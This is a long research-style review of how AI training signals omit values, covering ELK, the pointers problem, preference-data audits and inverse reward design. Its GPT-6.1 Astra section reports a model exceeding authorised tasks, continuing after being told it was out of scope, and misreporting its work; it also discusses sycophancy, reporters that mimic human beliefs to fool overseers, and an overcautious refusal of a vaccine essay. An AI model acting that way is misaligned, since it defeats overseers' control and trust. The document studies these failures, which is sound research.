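A function that matches an ordinary person's judgement of harm may still not be reliable enough to optimise. Suppose a planner generates 10,000 ways of delivering a coffee, half of them harmful, and a language model screens them. It approves all the harmless plans and wrongly approves 0.1% of the harmful ones, which is five plans. If the planner picks an approved plan at random, the chance of harm is about one in a thousand. If it picks the fastest approved plan, and the harmful plans are faster because they skip precautions, it will choose one of those five.

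### Knowing a value and being driven by it

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a value into the system's preferences, and that the value's complexity makes this harder because there is more to get right. Barnett answered that he was claiming MIRI had also expected difficulty in writing the values down, and that he had never accused it of expecting AI to misunderstand people. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would have such good language abilities so early.

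Barnett and Yudkowsky also disagree about which values the function has to capture. Barnett means the judgements that ordinary people make. Yudkowsky has also written about what people would want after ideal reflection, which Barnett regards as an aspiration rather than the minimum needed to avoid disaster. GPT-4's answers give some evidence about people's ordinary judgements, but much weaker evidence about what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

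Bensinger argued that giving a system a way to consult good judgement doesn't solve the problem by itself. A program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. Another commenter found the comparison unfair because the person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system and have access to all its information.

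Bensinger's more important argument is that contact with the world corrects an AI system's false beliefs but not its bad values. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will make wrong predictions, and the same flaw will probably affect its reasoning about other subjects. But a system that doesn't value human welfare can still predict chemistry perfectly. The commenter 1a3orn objected that training corrects whatever its designers choose to score. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct as much as false beliefs.

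That seems right for conduct the designers thought to score and could judge. Bensinger's argument is stronger for an omitted value, because no example penalises the system for ignoring it.

Another reply is that a better understanding of people may not make training less likely to settle on the wrong goal. Suppose, as a rough model, that every extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training finds it. If the right goal takes 1,000 bits and a wrong one that fits the data equally well takes 990, the odds favour the wrong goal by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. A system that understands people better might need only 30 bits for the right goal and 20 for the wrong one, but the odds would be the same. Feedback can overcome these odds if the two goals lead to different behaviour in training, but not if the feedback never covers the omitted value.

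Barnett is more optimistic about this step too. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but thinks it more plausible that alignment generalises well. He adds that this doesn't guarantee that smarter systems will be easy to align. Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who sides with MIRI on this point, grants that current language models do care about people's preferences. He doubts that powerful systems will care robustly, meaning that they will care about nothing else and will keep caring in new situations and under much stronger optimisation.

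An AI may not need to care in the way a person does. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a system with alien motivations might still be reliable enough outside its training data, but that relying on this is extremely dangerous with systems smarter than people.

### Three questions

Much of this argument becomes clearer if "understands human values" is split into three questions:

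- Can the model represent the value?
- Does the training signal refer to the value?
- Does the resulting behaviour follow it?

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give advice on home repairs. Before this training, the underlying language model can already explain why people should check a wall for cables before drilling. The company asks raters to compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include a warning about cables. The raters are sitting at desks and find the warning tedious, so they choose the answer without it 60% of the time.

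A reward model learns from these choices. Under the standard choice formula with β = 1, the weight on the warning is

ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41

so training will teach the chatbot to leave the warning out. If someone asks whether to check for cables before drilling, it can still say yes. The model can represent the value, but the training signal refers to what raters like to read.

A better language model wouldn't fix this. Reward models often start as copies of a language model, so they should begin with everything it has learned, as one commenter on Barnett's post points out. In this example, that knowledge helps the reward model recognise warnings and give them lower scores. Unlike the cup arm, the reward model has the relevant feature but gives it the wrong weight.

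Now suppose the company pays electricians to rate the answers, and they reward warnings. The training signal then covers safety, but the chatbot may still leave out some warnings. If all the training questions about walls mention drilling, it may learn to warn people who are drilling but not someone hammering in a long nail. The new reward model would score an answer without the warning badly, so the fault is in what the chatbot learned, not in the objective.

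The sycophantic GPT-4o update looks like a real case in which a model could represent a value that its training signal did not adequately protect. The model could presumably have explained what is wrong with flattery even while its training rewarded flattery.

Following Barnett's proposal, the company could bypass the raters by asking the language model which answer is safer and training the chatbot on its verdicts. The training signal would then draw on everything the model can represent about safety. But it would be difficult to ensure that the model judges safety itself rather than what looks safe to the people who trained it.

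### What do people's values refer to?

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why this is hard even with a perfectly rational person. She chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | a]

where u is her utility and the average is taken over her own beliefs. X stands for the things her utility depends on, such as whether her neighbour is happy. Most of these are latent variables, meaning that she infers them from what she sees and hears. She sees a smile, but what she values is the happiness she takes it to indicate.

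A person who values happiness cares about the happiness itself, not her estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds to rank. One world contains a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show the genocide, she ranks that world as high as a similar one without it. If they show news reports of mass graves, she ranks it low. The system may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

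This resembles the case of the evaluator who judged a software installation from an incomplete log, except that the evaluator and the assistant agreed on what an installation was. Wentworth adds that a person's picture of the world may contain things that the system's picture doesn't, and that some of them may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, no fact about the world can satisfy that wish.

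More ordinary cases are also difficult. Suppose someone in the early nineteenth century believes that bad air causes disease, and asks a modern machine to keep bad air out of her house. The machine's model of the world includes smells, carbon dioxide and bacteria, but not "bad air". If it removes the smells, she will be satisfied at first, but her family could still catch cholera from the water. If it purifies the water instead, it probably does what she would have wanted had she known more, but it has decided for her what "bad air" refers to.

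The machine can't avoid the choice by adopting the person's model of the world, because its predictions would then be as bad as hers. If it uses its own model, her values may refer to things that model doesn't contain. Designers can improve the machine's model, but they have to take the person's as it is.

Some concepts are less troublesome. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that studying one tree helps predict others. Even an alien intelligence could discover that pattern. Language models give some reason for optimism because they learn how people use such words, including words for things that nobody can measure directly.

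One commenter on the post argued that a capable system will understand what people mean by their words, and what better-informed people would want the words to refer to. Wentworth replied that the training signal must also target those meanings. Suppose training rewards a system for getting him to push a button, and he promises to push it in return for a fusion power plant design. The system may know exactly what he wants and still supply a design with side effects he won't notice until after he pushes the button.

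### Translating between two models of the world

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study a similar problem in which the system already has the relevant knowledge and people need to elicit it. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place.

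To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train it on simple cases where they are confident of the answers, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

The training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator answers by converting the predictor's picture of events into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

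| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera clumsily | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes |

The training data can include only the first three situations, because people would give the wrong answer in the fourth. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores. If the people labelling the data make any mistakes, the human simulator, which copies human beliefs, scores higher. With 20 mistakes in 10,000 labels, it can match every label, while the truthful reporter is marked wrong on 20.

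The direct translator also needs to convert the predictor's model of the world into the person's. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at every point in space. The conversion is simple in this example because the translator can find the point where the diamond is and check which of the three places contains it.

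The problem becomes harder when the AI's model of the world and the person's divide it up differently. An ontology is the set of things a model of the world is made of, and ontology identification means finding what in the AI's ontology corresponds to the things people talk about. Suppose the vault repairs the diamond by replacing its atoms one at a time, and the owner asks whether it is still her diamond. The predictor may track every atom without containing anything that corresponds to "her diamond". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

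Some proposed fixes favour reporters that behave less like human simulators. The centre discusses one in *ELK prize results*. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, whatever the predictor has inferred about events off camera, so designers could reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video, which would make its answers vary without making them more truthful.

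Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore don't establish that real systems will turn out this way. They find it plausible that the simple method would produce a truthful reporter, since the predictor already has to understand the situation, but they don't think it's obvious which reporter training would find. Correct answers to questions people can check therefore give an overseer limited evidence that the reporter's other answers are correct.

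### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

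Users care whether a model stays within scope, and a model can easily describe what that means, so the case raises all three questions. Someone with access to the model and its training could investigate them by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, whether its earlier actions were within scope, and by scoring those actions with the training reward.

| Possible fault | Does it classify the actions correctly? | Which behaviour does the training reward favour? |
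|---|---|---|
| It cannot represent the limits of its task | No | Either |
| The training signal leaves scope out or gives it too little weight | Yes | Going beyond scope |
| Its behaviour doesn't follow the training signal | Yes | Stopping to ask |

The best public evidence about the first column comes from a related model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, which Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes as the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that its instructions did not authorise, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of tests of GPT-5.5. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope.

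AISI also found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In those runs, it could represent the limit. The tests did not use OpenAI's standard safeguards, and AISI cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The model's written reasoning may also not reveal the cause of its behaviour. Still, the behaviour looks much more like a failure to follow a known rule than the result of a missing feature.

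It is less clear why the model didn't follow the rule. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training may have rewarded completing tasks more effectively than it discouraged overstepping.

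For example, with invented numbers, suppose completing a task is worth 1 and stopping to ask for permission is worth 0.7. Going out of scope costs 0.3 if the training system detects it, which happens 40% of the time. Completing the task by going out of scope is then worth

1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88

on average, so training favours overstepping. The penalty would have to exceed 0.75 before asking paid better. In such a case the rule would be known and the objective would still have a specification gap, because the training signal gives scope less weight than the designers intended. "A known rule not followed" describes the behaviour, and an omission in the training signal can be the cause.

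It is also possible that the training signal penalised overstepping enough but the model didn't apply the lesson in the new tests. The public reports don't include the reward scores that would distinguish these explanations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and that the original report did not name them. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline.

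The inaccurate accounts also matter for Barnett's proposal, because judging whether a particular piece of work went well requires an accurate description of what happened. If the only description comes from the model that did the work, even an excellent judge of human values may approve something that never took place. These results don't refute the idea of asking a language model which outcomes are good, since a model can be honest about ethical questions in general and still misreport its own work.

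## How can overseers find what a language model's training signal leaves out?

OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its tasks, so anyone looking into its training would know to check how the reward treated scope. An omission that hasn't yet caused visible trouble is harder to find. An overseer can miss it even after reading a complete description of the objective, because the description only lists what the objective includes. The overseer has to compare the objective with something outside it, such as disagreements among the people who gave feedback, the behaviour of other models or the standards of a profession.

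### Could the data have shown it?

A training signal can leave something out before anyone gives feedback, because of which responses people are asked to compare. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) calls a preference measurable if the responses being compared differ on it. Suppose a company collects 10,000 comparisons of home-repair answers, and in every pair either both answers warn about cables in the wall or neither does. The company can't learn from people's choices whether they prefer answers with the warning.

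To find out which preferences a dataset can measure, Movva and colleagues turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other in each pair of responses. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the model's answers correlate significantly with the feature.

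None of these steps uses people's choices, so a company can take them before it pays anyone to choose. Participants in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to have conversations about values with a chatbot, but the responses they saw varied in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and they differed more in content, for example in whether they discussed the environment or social justice. A company that used only PRISM would learn whether people want a chatbot to engage with questions about abortion, but probably less about what they want it to say.

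An overseer still has to bring her own idea of what should vary, and check whether it is on the resulting list.

### What people chose

In the last step of the method, a regression estimates, for each feature, how much more or less often people choose a response that has it, after allowing for length. Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets this way, and the table gives one result from each of five.

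| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in how often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
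| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

The participants don't seem to have been against sustainability. Three-quarters of them described themselves as politically left or centre, and when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. But a reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise the subject even in answers to questions where it matters.

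The first two rows conflict. People on LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often when the other response was unsafe, while the people behind HH-RLHF preferred a refusal to help with something violent or illegal. Developers often mix datasets, and a mixture can lose a value that each part contains. Suppose 65% of the choices in one dataset favour refusing harmful requests, and 65% in another of the same size favour complying. The mixture is split 50–50, so the weight on refusing is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

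The 32 features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Averaged over the datasets, the features account for 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, which leaves about a third unexplained. Some participants in Community Alignment also wrote down why they chose a response. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 such reasons matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The unmatched reasons are an obvious place to look for values that the features missed, though some were too short or vague to match anything.

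The researchers also removed non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. The descriptions therefore give little evidence of whether people rewarded, for example, secure code.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a different procedure for a similar purpose. A language model reads two responses and which one a person preferred, then proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests whether it helps a language model reproduce people's choices. The principles that help most become a short "constitution" that people can read and edit.

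In one test, the researchers reversed all the choices in a dataset of 648 comparisons, so that the better response usually lost. A language model given a constitution drawn from half of the data agreed with 61% of the reversed choices in the other half, compared with 34% without the constitution. The constitution therefore contained information about preferences that the model would not have assumed.

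By default, the last step of the procedure discards every principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. If cables come up in 2% of home-repair questions, the constitution won't mention them, even if people chose the answer with the warning every time. An overseer who took the constitution for a full list of what the data reward would report a gap that isn't there, and she couldn't tell it from a real one.

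Movva and colleagues compared their own method with the older one on five datasets, taking ten features per dataset from each. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the older method's. The older method also missed the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena. The comparison is not independent, since they designed one of the methods. When they put both sets of features into the same regression, each set still contributed to the prediction, so using both methods may be worthwhile.

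Both methods are better at exposing a value with the wrong sign than one with no weight. A reader can object to a line such as "Refuses the request, −31 points", but if people never thought about cables, there will be no line about cables for the reader to notice.

### When one score hides two groups

When people disagree, it can be a sign that the reward model is missing information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. The other users may need the grant to afford university.

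Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and reading about the grant costs each of them 1 unit of value, while each low-income user gains 20. On average, including the information is worth

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2

per user, so the chatbot should include it. But a comparison records only which answer a user prefers and not by how much. Since 80% prefer the answer without the grant, the standard choice formula with β = 1 gives the information a weight of ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, and training removes it. The reward model has no input for income, so it has to give one score for everybody, and that score reflects the number of people on each side.

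Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare all pairs of answers equally often, the standard method ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each would win, which voting theorists call the Borda count. They also prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. An overseer who finds hidden context will therefore often have to ask people something else, such as how much they care.

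To detect it, the researchers train a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wider range means that the answer's value depends more on something hidden. The model can learn this from choices alone when there are three answers to compare, but not when there are only two. Suppose the chatbot can also offer an ordinary essay tip or an excellent one. In both groups, 95% of users prefer the excellent tip to the ordinary one. Low-income users rank the grant information above both tips, and high-income users rank it below both.

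The grant information then wins 20% of its comparisons with either tip. A model that gives each answer a single score can't reproduce this pattern. The excellent tip has to score ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 above the ordinary one to beat it 95% of the time, and the grant information has to score 1.39 below the ordinary one. The grant information is then 4.33 below the excellent tip, so it should win only 1.3% of those comparisons. Giving the grant information a wide range of scores fits much better, because a slightly better rival answer then hardly changes how often the grant information wins.

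To sum up a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = (variance of the average scores) / (variance of the average scores + average variance within each answer's range)

The measure is 1 if the text of the answers accounts for all the variation in value, and it falls as hidden context matters more. The researchers tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They pooled the two halves without labeling which criterion applied to each pair. They tried two versions of the reward model, one that describes each answer's range of possible scores as a bell curve and one that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

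| Training data | r² with bell curves | r² with fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, with the criterion hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest when the researchers hid the criterion. Hiding it also affected how ordinary single-score reward models scored responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Given pairs of responses, the model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful one higher in 25.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone. When the researchers cautiously scored each response by a value near the bottom of its range, the version with fixed scores reduced this to 13.4% and was nearly as accurate on helpfulness as before.

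But the number means little by itself, because a value of 0.53 came from the pooled data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other. An overseer would need to compare it with the number from a similar dataset without the hidden variable, and she usually won't have one. The ranges for individual answers are probably more useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers with the widest ranges and working out why people disagree about them.

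Some of what an overseer finds will be unimportant. In Community Alignment, the feature that divided people most was whether a response used paragraphs or bullet points, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of participants preferred paragraphs. Such disagreement also widens the ranges. Missing something important is the more dangerous error. If all the raters find cable warnings tedious, they agree, so the ranges are narrow and r² is high. Similarly, if the admissions chatbot had had no low-income users, nobody would have disagreed about the grant.

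### What the evaluators thought they were judging

Evaluators also agree when they all miss the same flaw. Lang and Forré suggest interpreting each rating based on what the evaluator believed about the work, which may be wrong. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates code samples and cares about four features. The table shows how strongly she believes each feature is present.

| Code sample | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
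|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sample D contains a security vulnerability that she didn't notice. In this model, her rating is found by multiplying her belief about each feature by the weight she gives it, then adding the results. Since the first column contains only zeros, her ratings would be the same whatever weight she gave to vulnerabilities. A learner could even conclude that she likes vulnerabilities, and that conclusion would be consistent with her feedback.

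Suppose she also rates sample E, which is valid but has an obvious vulnerability that she notices. She rates D 5 and E −3 (the ratings are invented). She believes the two samples differ only in the vulnerability, so its weight must be −8. If the software has data showing that D is vulnerable too, it can correct D's value from 5 to −3, even though she never found the flaw. A standard learner would do worse because it receives the actual features of D and E, which are the same, and has to fit both ratings with a single score. If her other ratings put the weight on validity at 5, the best fit gives vulnerabilities a weight of −4, so valid code with a security hole still gets a positive score of 1.

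Lang and Forré prove more generally that the software can recover the evaluator's values if the true features of everything the system might do can be built by adding and subtracting her beliefs about the things she rated. She can miss a flaw in some samples, provided she notices that kind of flaw in others.

This calculation needs a list of the features she cares about, a record of which ones are present, and a record of what she believed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has such a list, and propose using a language model's internal representations instead. One version of the model would represent what the work contains. A second version, either an earlier and less capable one or one prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, would imitate the evaluator's understanding. The software would use the second version to find the weights that explain her ratings, then apply those weights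 to the first.

They acknowledge that the imitation is the weak point. Earlier studies found that a model's internal state can sometimes reveal that a statement is false even when the model's output presents it as true. A copy that imitates the evaluator might still represent the vulnerability in D internally. The software would then treat the vulnerability as something she had seen and didn't mind.

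The proposal is purely theoretical so far, but the column of zeros suggests a check that doesn't depend on it. An overseer can include a few samples that obviously have each kind of flaw that matters, and see whether the ratings fall. If the ratings never fall for a flaw, the feedback can't teach a model to avoid it. The check only covers flaws the overseer has thought of.

### Where models with the same rules behave differently

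Companies also write documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their models should behave, and use them in training. These documents can have omissions too. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, look for omissions by finding requests that models answer very differently. Models trained under a specification should behave alike when it settles what to do, but they have more room to differ when it doesn't.

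The researchers started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in people's conversations with Claude, far more than a specification usually covers. They drew random pairs of values and had language models write more than 410,000 requests where no answer can fully satisfy both values in a pair. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that says, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

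Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model rated each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these ratings and counted 1.5 or more as high. At that level, at least two models' ratings must differ by three or more points.

They then checked five OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification that was public at the time. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. The judges found that all five answers violated the spec for 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and for 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

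Five very different answers give more chances that at least one is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when all five fail, the fault often lies in the specification, and the cases they read support this. In some, two principles conflicted, so answering a risky question broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume that users have good intentions.

Disagreement and compliance together allow four combinations, and the researchers found different problems in them.

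| | All answers comply | No answer complies |
|---|---|---|
| The models disagree | The specification may lack a criterion | Principles may conflict or be ambiguous |
| The models agree | No sign of a problem | The models may share a habit that the specification rules out |

Omissions are most likely to show in the upper left cell. In one case, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some added advice on staying safe and others just refused, but every answer complied with the specification. Nothing in the specification made the more helpful refusals better than the bare ones. In a sample of requests on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed, all five answers complied 17.9% of the time. If that rate holds for all 26,295 such requests, overseers would have about 4,700 to read, and in many of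 them the designers may have meant to leave the choice open.

A search based on disagreement alone would miss cases where the models all breach the specification in the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models declined to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, apparently out of concern for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach because the specification asks models to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

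These percentages depend heavily on the judges. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three judges reached only 0.42. Among requests at the highest level of disagreement, the share for which all five answers fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer. One of the judges' disputes was about an omission. A parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge passed it because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because of what it left out. The specification doesn't settle which of them was right.

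The method can miss gaps in the lower left cell. Models that learn from similar data may all lack the same value and so agree, and judges who compare their answers with the specification won't object if it lacks that value too. Zhang and colleagues report that the requests underrepresent serious biological and chemical risks because safety measures stopped the models from writing many of the high-risk requests.

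### Checking the reward model or the rubric directly

Overseers can test a reward model on a benchmark whose judgements did not come from its training data. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena's votes and tested it on RewardBench 2. In the safety section, it picked the right answer 8.9% of the time. A model that ignored safety would score about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so this one had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The researchers then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where their feature for refusals was strongest. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, without a measurable loss elsewhere.

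In this case, the benchmark revealed a fault that the description of the data then explained. But benchmarks can also miss a value, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update was released.

Other researchers look inside the reward model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes training sparse autoencoders on a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find which internal features raise or lower the reward. It suggests checking that features the designers wanted, such as honesty, raise the reward and that deception and sycophancy don't. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model. People can't review so many features by hand, so GPT-4o describes them. One feature that raises the reward, for example, responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respectful communication.

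An overseer can search such descriptions for each value on her own list. If she finds nothing about physical safety, the reward model may ignore it, or it may spread the idea over several features, or GPT-4o may have described the relevant feature badly. A more direct test is to take a few hundred answers, write each with and without a warning about cables, and compare the scores. If the warning lowers the scores, the reward model has learned the raters' impatience. If the scores hardly change, it gives the warning little or no weight. The test is easy once somebody has thought of cables, and an overseer could get that idea from an electrician's safety manual.

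Some developers grade answers with a rubric, a written checklist that gives points for each criterion. A good place to look for missing criteria is in pairs of answers that get the same score even though experts agree that one is better. Suppose a rubric for home-repair answers gives 5 points for correct steps, 3 for clarity and 2 for tone. Two answers are identical except that only the first mentions cables, and both get 10. If electricians choose the first every time, they are using a criterion that the rubric lacks.

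The regression that Movva and colleagues use could make this search systematic. In simplified form, it predicts the chance that a person chooses the first of two answers as

P = σ(α + βz + γx)

where z is how much more the first answer has of some feature, x is a quantity to allow for, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Here β is the weight on the feature, not the rationality coefficient. The researchers always used the difference in length as x. With the difference in rubric scores as x instead, a feature whose β stayed clearly above or below zero would be one that affects people's choices and that the rubric doesn't fully cover. They didn't try this, and it would work only as well as the people making the choices. Electricians would reveal the missing warning, but raters who find warnings tedious would make it look as if the rubric should penalise them.

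### Planting an omission on purpose

The best test of all these methods would be to remove a known value from a training signal and see whether overseers who don't know about it can find the gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues came close when they hid the criterion behind each comparison, but they knew what they had hidden and used a statistic to detect the gap. A fall in r² from 0.89 to 0.53 shows that something is missing but not what it is, and they didn't ask anyone to work that out.

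Findeis and colleagues made up datasets of 30 comparisons from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the constitutions that their software produced often matched the rules closely. Recovering planted rules is easier than finding a missing value, because ten comparisons in each dataset supported each rule, while a missing value provides no such examples.

Movva and colleagues had three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rate 47 features. The researchers rated all of them as clear and 41 as helpful for understanding what people prefer, but nobody asked them what was missing. These experiments therefore don't measure how often an overseer using such tools would notice a real gap, so an overseer who finds none can't tell how reassured to be.

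## What can a system do about omissions nobody has identified?

A system can act cautiously wherever its objective might be wrong, which limits the damage from gaps that nobody has found. The extreme version is to hold every omitted attribute fixed, which prevents loss but can also stop the system from doing its job. Researchers have looked for forms of caution that interfere less with that job.

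### The objective as evidence

People usually write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes her objective literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

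Inverse reward design treats the written objective as evidence of what Alice wants in the places she was thinking of. An objective that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so her failure to write one tells the robot nothing about lava. In the notation used so far, the robot assumes that

P(θ_written | θ) ∝ exp(β θᵀφ̃)

where θ is what she really wants, φ̃ is the average feature values of the behaviour that her written weights produce in the training environment, and β is how good she is at writing objectives. The lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes, because the training environment has no lava. The lava weight therefore drops out, as the weight on distance did for the cup arm when the person sat in the far corner, but this robot can take its ignorance into account.

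Suppose each step lowers the reward by 1, a route across one square of unfamiliar terrain saves four steps, and the weight on that terrain is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

| Weight on the terrain | Value of crossing, compared with going round |
|---|---|
| −10 | −6 |
| 0 | +4 |
| +10 | +14 |

A planner that averages over the three cases expects to gain 4 and crosses, just as it would if it were certain that the weight was 0. A worst-case planner compares −6 for crossing with 0 for going round, so it goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning because averaging discards the uncertainty that the robot has preserved.

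The robot would instead cross under another cautious rule, which minimises maximum regret, the most it could lose by not having made the other choice. Crossing has a maximum regret of 6, while going round has one of 14 because the terrain might be valuable. Without the +10 case, the maximum regret of going round would be only 4, and the robot would go round. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports that regret-minimising policies did much better than worst-case ones, but it scored both by regret, which regret-minimising policies are designed to limit.

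Worst-case planning also depends on how the software encodes the squares. Suppose it records 0 for the unfamiliar square and −1 for an ordinary one, instead of 1 and 0. The difference between the routes is the same, so the averaging planner still crosses. But crossing is now worth 4 for certain, while going round could score −10, so the worst-case planner now crosses too. The planner therefore needs a reference point whose value it holds fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the typical feature values from training worked best in their preliminary tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

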